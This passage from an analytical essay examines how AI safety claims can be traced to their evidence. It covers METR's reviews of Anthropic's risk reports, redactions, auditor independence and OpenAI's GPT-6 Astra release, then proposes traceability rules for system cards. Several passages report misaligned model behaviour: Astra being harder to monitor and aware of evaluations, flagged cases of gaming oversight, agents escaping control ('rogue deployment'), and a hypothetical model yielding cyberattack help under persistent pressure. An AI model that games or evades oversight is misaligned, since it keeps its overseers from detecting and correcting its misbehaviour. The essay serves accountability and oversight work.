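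METR's more serious objection, which correcting the miscount would not have resolved, was to the inference drawn from the survey. The sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to support much of a conclusion about the overall level of risk. The framing of the questions was also a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

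METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by May there was other evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated one of those fields. So the conclusion was probably true, but Anthropic published it before having adequate grounds. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion held up would have missed this problem.

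Anthropic planned to revise the public report after receiving the criticism, so METR published one review of the original and another that anticipated the changes. The second, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended reading the first review, which describes the report as METR originally received it. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report separately and listed the differences between its two reviews. In both cases METR expected the final public text to match the revised draft in content, though not necessarily word for word. To tell whether METR checked a particular sentence, a reader therefore has to know which version it comes from.

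### Evidence that METR saw and readers cannot

On 5 November METR published two further documents, based on much wider access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a private version of the August report and extensive other data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

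SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's test for when such automation may become a concern, "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached this point, but that it was less confident of this than before. METR's finding suggests that the evidence left the question more open than "not yet met" conveys, though "plausible" falls well short of "probable" and doesn't prove Anthropic's statement false. The finding also shows why an overall risk rating can't replace the claims it rests on. A board member who was told only that METR agreed the risk was low would not learn that the threshold might already have been met.

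The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

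That is a legitimate reason for the redactions, and it is hard to avoid here because the facts that best show how much AI is helping one company's researchers are likely to be the ones a competitor would most like to have. If faster progress elsewhere would itself be dangerous, there is a safety argument for the redactions as well as a commercial one. Even so, the public cannot examine the main evidence for the conclusion.

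METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents. The assessment still shows readers roughly where the gaps are, which system cards usually don't do.

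Knowing where the gaps are matters more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it meant. Two competent reviewers with the same access might have reached different conclusions, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

### Terms of access and the reviewer's independence

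Anthropic changed its terms for outside review between the work for the October review and that for the November ones. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team company hardware, a workspace, and access to internal tools and systems almost equal to that of its own risk assessment staff. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. In the November assessment, Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information. This means it can still remove evidence that would persuade readers of a verdict it dislikes, although it can no longer suppress the verdict itself.

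Amodei had proposed in September that every leading developer accept embedded evaluators of this kind, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the professional rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties.

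The point about authority is correct, and nothing in the published reviews rebuts it. The reviews do contain some evidence that METR is independent. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to write that a client's report is far from adequate, or that the client may have missed its own warning threshold. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of catastrophic risk in May, October and November, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it agreed because the evidence was good or because it gave a familiar company the benefit of the doubt. Seeing the evidence would help them judge, though most of the best evidence in the November assessment is redacted.

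### Three layers of one release

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 allows a comparison that needs no special access, because the company published the layers itself. They differ a good deal in tone:

| Layer | What it tells readers about Astra |
|---|---|
| Announcement | It is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" |
| Safety overview | It drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol |
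| System card | It is much harder to monitor than previous models, and unusually aware that it is being evaluated |

The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the claim in the first row. Its second paragraph gives scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but no figure for alignment. The last row's description of the system card comes from Transformer, a publication that covers AI, which found in the card a "worrying picture" of a model with dangerously powerful cybersecurity capabilities that researchers cannot understand or confidently control. A strong cybersecurity result can therefore appear as an achievement in the announcement and a hazard in the card, even if both documents are accurate.

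As evidence that Astra is "aligned", the overview cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many of the more serious flags as Sol. This is a large test on realistic work, and much better evidence than a general assurance. But it compares Astra with only one other OpenAI model, so it cannot support the claim that Astra is "the world's most aligned model", which covers every developer's models.

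The finding that Astra is harder to monitor also affects how to read the flags, because the count depends on how much misbehaviour the monitoring system catches as well as on how the model behaves. For example, Sol might misbehave in 100 tasks and be flagged in 80 of them, while Astra is flagged in 40. If the monitor also catches 80% of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved in 50 tasks, half as many as Sol. If it catches only 40%, Astra misbehaved in 100 tasks, which is no improvement. The true figure depends on whether the loss of visibility affected this particular monitor, and by how much, but a reader who sees only the overview's figure would have no reason to check.

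Astra's awareness of being evaluated raises a similar doubt about its other alignment tests, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The announcement's claim that Astra is the best-aligned model in the world may be true, but the evidence is too weak to justify making it without qualification. This weakness matters more because OpenAI's policy treats alignment as the primary means of preventing misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection. If monitoring reveals less than it used to, more depends on the alignment evidence.

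OpenAI published the adverse findings, and critics of the announcement relied heavily on its system card. The card also has a dated log of changes. On 22 September OpenAI recorded that it had corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations, and that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. In another entry it reported removing a confusing chart and adding examples of the model's reasoning in cases OpenAI had flagged as gaming oversight.

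The log helps with traceability, because a journalist who quoted the old medical figure can find out that it was wrong and when OpenAI corrected it. The entry on the medical test shows which values in the card's main text have changed, but anyone who wants to know whether the same figure appears in an announcement, a sales presentation or another company's comparison has to search for it.

### Other developers, and claims too vague to check

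METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents used inside a company operate outside its control, from 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, apart from redactions explicitly noted in the report, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

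Readers of the pilot, unlike readers of the November assessment, know from this sentence that METR's conclusions do not mostly rest on evidence they cannot read. They still have to trust METR's account of what it saw. The pilot also shows that several competing developers can accept a common rule for disclosing redactions, at least on a trial basis. Its subject may have made this easier, since evidence about whether a company controls its agents is probably less useful to a rival than evidence about how it speeds up research.

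Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. On this view, it is premature to talk of "auditing" safety claims, and outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

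Cotra's complaint does not quite apply to every claim. METR showed that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and it could compare a numerical threshold for the pace of research with the company's internal data. But the complaint fits "the world's most aligned model" well. Even if OpenAI cited every test it has ever run, a reader would not know what result would have made that claim false.

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves and need to trust only that the investigators are not lying. Publication would also let companies copy one another's safety methods and outsiders see which evaluators do careful work. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time will keep some evidence unpublished. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging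 Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

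## Traceability rules for AI safety summaries

METR's reviewers had read both Anthropic's reports and the underlying evidence, so they could tell where the reports went beyond it. Seven rules would let more people make that comparison and would prevent some overstatements before publication. Much of the material for the rules comes from two proposals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors to verify leading developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for how system cards report benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Neither proposal contains all seven rules, so some are inferences from the failures described earlier.

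| Rule | Overstatement it should stop | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Every material claim has a trace link to an exact item | Claims without evidence, or with evidence that nobody can find | Sources |
| No claim is stronger or broader than that item | Dropped qualifiers and widened scope | Inference |
| The summary includes counter-evidence and unfinished work | Omitted failures, and open work reported as closed | Sources for safety case reports, inference for the summary page |
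| The developer marks each redaction, and a reviewer with full access says whether it changes the conclusion | Claims that look stronger because the contrary evidence is secret | Sources |
| Links name the model version and the date | Claims that outlive the version tested | Sources |
| An independent checker samples links in both directions | Faults that the author missed or hid | Sources for sampling, inference for both directions |
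| The developer corrects errors publicly | Claims that stay in use after someone has disproved them | Inference |

### A trace record for one sentence

Suppose that an imaginary developer is about to release a model called Heron 3. The draft summary states, "Heron 3 refuses requests for help with cyberattacks." Before publication, an engineer fills in a trace record for the sentence:

| Field | Entry |
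|---|---|
| Claim | Summary, sentence 14 |
| Supporting evidence | Test report CY-07, single requests in English: 400 refusals in 400 attempts |
| Version and date tested | Build 41, 2 March |
| Version for release | Build 46, 20 March |
| Counter-evidence | Test report CY-07, long conversations in English: usable help in 12 of 200 |
| Unfinished work | Repeat of both tests on build 46, due 5 April |
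| Redactions | The wording of the requests; an outside reviewer has read them and says they do not change the results |

The author of the sentence was thinking of the 400 refusals, which are real. But the sentence covers every kind of request, and the model gave usable help in 6% of the conversations in which a tester kept pressing after a refusal. Nobody has tested the build that customers will use. The engineer therefore rewrites the sentence:

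"An earlier build of Heron 3 refused 400 single requests in English for help with cyberattacks, but gave usable help in 12 of 200 longer conversations. Tests of the released build are due on 5 April."

This wording is 36 words long instead of eight, and it is much less effective as advertising. The developer might reasonably postpone the release until the tests are finished.

The counter-evidence field is the hardest to fill in, because the engineer has to look for results that the original sentence does not cite. An engineer who looked only at the 400 refusals would leave it blank. The field should therefore never be blank. If the engineer finds no counter-evidence, the entry should name the list of tests they searched.

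### Exact links

In clause 10.3.2, the Ministry of Defence already requires reports to be traceable to their evidence, and the climate panel prints chapter references beside its main findings. For AI, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to link their overall conclusions about a model's risk to the test results.

General management standards do not ensure traceability. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that an organisation can adopt the US government's AI risk framework, or gain certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and still be unable to show what a given AI-generated claim was based on. Academic work on AI safety cases has a similar weakness. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies and finds that many do not specify how evidence links to claims, how recent the evidence is or whether anyone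 could reproduce it.

The main drawback of these rules is that they take up authors' time, which is scarce before a release. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports to aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. They argue that a common standard saves time because authors know what to include. Links are also easiest to record while the author still has the test report open. A developer that has no time to link a reassuring claim to its evidence can leave the claim out.

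An author could evade the rule by deciding that a claim is not "material", or by never writing it as a sentence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes six model cards from one publisher with claims of equivalence based on the same kind of evidence. The claim appears in prose in three cards, only as two scores side by side in two, and only in a table cell in one. A rule that covered only sentences would have missed half of them, so the rule also has to cover tables, charts and headings.

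Most links in a system card would lead to files that the public cannot open. The developer's own staff, an auditor or a regulator could still use them. A public label such as "internal test report, 2 March, build 41" also shows readers how old the evidence is, though it gives them no reason to believe the claim. Developers should mark such links as internal so that readers do not mistake them for public evidence.

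### Claims that match their evidence

A link is little use if the sentence goes beyond the linked evidence, and quoting that evidence exactly does not solve this. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to support medical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, 34% to 79% of the claims with an accurate quotation were fully supported by it. In one common type of failure, the quotation supported part of the claim and the model had added the rest.

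A developer that matches its claims to the evidence loses some good publicity, especially if its competitors do not do the same. Developers can evade the rule most easily by being vague, as with the state bans on misleading statements. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they wrote this down before seeing the results. For Heron 3, the developer might promise to withdraw its claim if the released build gave usable help in more than 1% of long conversations.

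Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for such conditions in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time, and found none (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

Reed and colleagues also found a case in which an accurate link to a real result would have misled readers. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. It scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling.

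OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio did not publish its recommended method until after the o3 report. Even so, a summary sentence that o3 was "no better than o1 on this test" would have matched its source exactly. A traceable summary can still mislead, so someone has to judge the test as well as the link. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and that they be free to choose their own methods instead of only confirming the developer's.

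### Failures and unfinished work

ONR expects a nuclear safety case to make clear how the operator is dealing with any outstanding issue that matters for safety, and the British defence standard calls for counter-evidence in the safety case report. McCaslin and colleagues also call for reporting notable disagreements about what the results mean. Applying these duties to the summary page is an inference, but the Nimrod safety case strongly supports it, because its customers did not read the reports that listed the open hazards.

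A developer that runs thousands of tests will have hundreds of minor failures, and a summary that listed them all would be long and would hide the serious ones. A workable threshold is to include a failure if a reader who knew of it would want a claim reworded. The 12 conversations with Heron 3 clearly meet that threshold. The summary can cover the rest with a one-line count, such as "31 of 40 planned tests complete".

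Developers could still dismiss a failure as a fault in the test, as the lifeboat contractor did with the ice, or avoid running a test they expect to go badly. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors specify their questions, measurements and success criteria before they know any results. If developers did the same for their own tests, readers could see which results were missing.

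### Secret and dangerous evidence

A developer should not publish the exact requests that led a model to give weapons advice. McCaslin and colleagues would let it omit such details from the public report if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, in which the developer's board would receive the full report and the public would get a summary with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. Applying the same attestation to a system card would be a small extension.

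Laws in California and New York already require developers to mark what they remove from certain documents. The reviewer would also state whether the missing material would change the conclusion, which is what matters most to a reader. For example, the reviewer could write, "The redacted examples make the monitoring look weaker, but we still agree that the risk is low," without revealing anything that would help an attacker. "We have reviewed the redacted material" would not be enough, because it leaves out how the material affects the conclusion.

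Each additional person who sees secret material adds a security risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and splitting the most sensitive material among different people. These arrangements cost money and slow the review, though companies already use similar ones when they let a possible buyer inspect their books.

The developer could evade the rule by leaving awkward material out of the unredacted version too, or by refusing to show that version. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. Ordinary readers often fail to assume the worst when a seller is silent, but an auditor is better placed to do so because the auditor knows which document the company withheld.

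### Versions, dates and corrections

McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact version of the model tested and the safeguards active during testing. Both matter because a developer can change a filter or the model's standing instructions without changing the model's name. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI systems that control robots, adds that the evidence should come with a list of changes that would require new tests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) goes further, proposing a ledger in which evidence from one deployment never counts towards another.

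Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large the change must be. If every small update cancelled every result, developers would either repeat tests constantly or call each update immaterial. A rule that requires less testing is to keep the old result but date it, as the corrected sentence about Heron 3 does. Readers can then see that the evidence comes from an earlier build, and the developer can reserve new tests for changes that are likely to matter.

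Suppose the released build gives usable help in 20 of 200 long conversations in the tests on 5 April. The developer should update the summary, leave the earlier wording visible, and give the date of the change and the reason for it. It should also correct any copies of the claim in its announcement and sales material, which is much easier if the trace record lists them. OpenAI's dated log of changes to the GPT-6 Astra system card is a partial model for this. This rule protects readers from the developer's mistakes. It differs from Brundage and colleagues' proposal to let a company correct factual errors in an auditor's draft, which protects the company.

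Corrections take little work, but they are embarrassing and might help a prosecutor show that the original statement was misleading. Regulators could make developers less reluctant to publish them by treating a prompt correction as evidence of good faith. Otherwise, a developer may be tempted to replace the file quietly or describe the correction as a "clarification". Readers could detect both by comparing archived copies of each published version.

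### Sampling the links

An outside checker does not need to follow every link. Suppose that a developer has published many claims and 5% of them are faulty. The probability that a random sample of 59 contains no faulty claim is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. For a short document the numbers are slightly better. If a system card makes 200 claims and ten are faulty, 51 are enough.

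The sample is much less likely to catch rare faults. If only 1% of a large set of claims are faulty, a sample of 59 links has about a 45% chance of including a faulty one, and the checker would need to sample 299 to raise that chance to 95%. If the only false claim on a card of 200 is the one about bioweapons, a sample of 59 will probably miss it. The checker should therefore examine every claim on which a release decision depends and sample the rest.

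The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every fault in the sample. A checker who notices only half of them has about a 78% chance of finding at least one, not 95%. Auditors could estimate the share a checker notices by planting some broken links and counting how many the checker catches. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a test for records of what AI agents have done, similarly degrades the evidence in a controlled way and measures an "overclaim rate".

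Downward tracing cannot find a bad result that no claim cites. For upward tracing, the checker draws a second sample from the test records and checks whether the summary reflects each one. The sample must come from a complete list of tests. If the developer compiles that list by hand, they could omit a test, so the checker should compare the list with a record that is harder to edit, such as the automatic logs of the computers that ran the tests.

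Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards of this kind, including random samples of logs, comparisons of public with private documents, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. They have these in mind for the highest of four levels of assurance:

| Level | How the auditor works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Relies heavily on what the company says, over a few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 |
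| 2, moderate | Relies mainly on direct evidence, over months | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Has continuous access to almost everything | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Assumes that the company may be trying to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

They describe these costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. In January they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible with current technology. Level 2 is the lowest level at which they expect an auditor to detect cherry-picked test results, so it is the natural minimum for sampling in both directions. Sampling would be a small part of the total cost, since checking 59 links at half an hour each takes about 30 hours.

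A developer could undermine the check by choosing a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and make their fees independent of the result. They accept that these rules are not enough while the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may still hope for more work, and they call for other ways of funding audits. The checker could also draw the sample after publication, so that nobody at the company knows in advance which links to tidy.

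### Diagrams, data formats and fingerprints

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles, and references to evidence, called solutions, go in circles. Arrows show which items support which claims, and a hollow diamond marks a claim the author has not yet developed. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) also has symbols for counter-evidence. A dashed arrow runs from the counter-evidence to whatever it challenges, and a cross marks anything the challenge has defeated.

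In a diagram for Heron 3, a dashed arrow would run from the results of the long conversations to the claim that the model refuses requests, and the claim would get a cross. For the change of build, the cross belongs on the arrow between the test of build 41 and a claim about build 46, because the test itself is sound. The SCSC standard warns that it is easy to challenge sound evidence by mistake when the fault is in the inference from it.

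A diagram like this makes unfinished work and defeated claims hard to overlook, but only if the author includes them. The standard cautions that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. An elaborate diagram can also create the "illusion of pictures" that Kelly warned about.

Authors can also store the argument as data in a standard format, the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026). Version 2.4 is still a beta, so version 2.3, from October 2023, is the one to follow for now. The University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* builds the format into software for checking mathematical proofs, so that authors can link claims to formally verified results. A program can then almost instantly list every claim that depends on a faulty test. It will find the affected sentences in the published summary only if somebody has entered those sentences as claims, a link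 that British defence rules leave out.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good method nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer printed the fingerprint of report CY-07 beside its claim, an auditor who received the report a year later could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had altered the file. The fingerprint would not reveal the report's contents, so this also works for secret evidence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* comes with a fingerprint for each source its audit archived.

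A matching fingerprint shows only that a file is unchanged, so it can't confirm that the contents are true. If an engineer invented the 400 refusals, the report's fingerprint would still match. A developer could also fingerprint several versions of a report and later produce the most flattering one, unless it had to publish a single dated list. To guard against such deception, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors at level 4 rely on logs that reveal any tampering across all of the company's computers.

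### Checking links with language models

Checking links by hand is slow when a safety case is large. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They asked four language models to review safety arguments drawn in GSN. The models found some real problems but also invented some, and some of their comments were too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Developers have since replaced all four models with much stronger ones.

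*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) divides the narrower task of checking a single link into three questions: whether the link opens, whether the source is about the right subject, and whether it supports the claim. One of the paper's examples cites a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The link works and the book covers the subject, but it describes the series as an infinite sum.

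One study tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with deliberate errors. Almost all of the links opened (98%), and 79% of the sources were relevant, but only 18% supported the claim. When judging whether a source supported its claim, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the differences between them could have been due to chance. Even among models with similar scores, some accepted too many bad citations and others rejected too many good ones. For a safety summary, accepting bad citations is the worse error.

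A model may also check whether a statement is correct instead of whether its citation supports it. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) includes statements that agreed with the radiologist's report but carried a citation that did not support them. A general language model accepted 88% of these because it mostly checked whether the statement was correct. A version trained for the task accepted 12%. A checker similar to the general model might approve a claim about Heron 3 because it sounded plausible, regardless of what report CY-07 contained.

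In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to trace numbers in research papers written by AI agents to the agents' own result files. This is the test closest to a system card. Human readers judged that 158 of the numbers were traceable and 53 were not. Only six of those 53 were missing from the files, while the other 47 were there but measured something else. For example, one paper reported a time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier.

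| Method | Untraceable numbers accepted, of 53 | Traceable numbers confirmed, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere in the files | 50 | 158 |
| Strict program that also compares the surrounding words | 7 | 78 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5.5) | 19 | About 150 |

Searching for a number in a large set of results is almost useless, because nearly every number appears there somewhere. The strict program's confirmations are much more reliable, but it misses half of the valid numbers. In a separate sample, human readers could trace 19 of the 31 numbers that the program had failed to confirm. A developer or journalist who treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore make many false accusations.

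The two better methods work best together. Of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used to adjust the program, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable. A developer could accept such links automatically and have a person check the rest. The auditor should still sample from all of the links, because otherwise nobody would look at a fault that both methods had missed.
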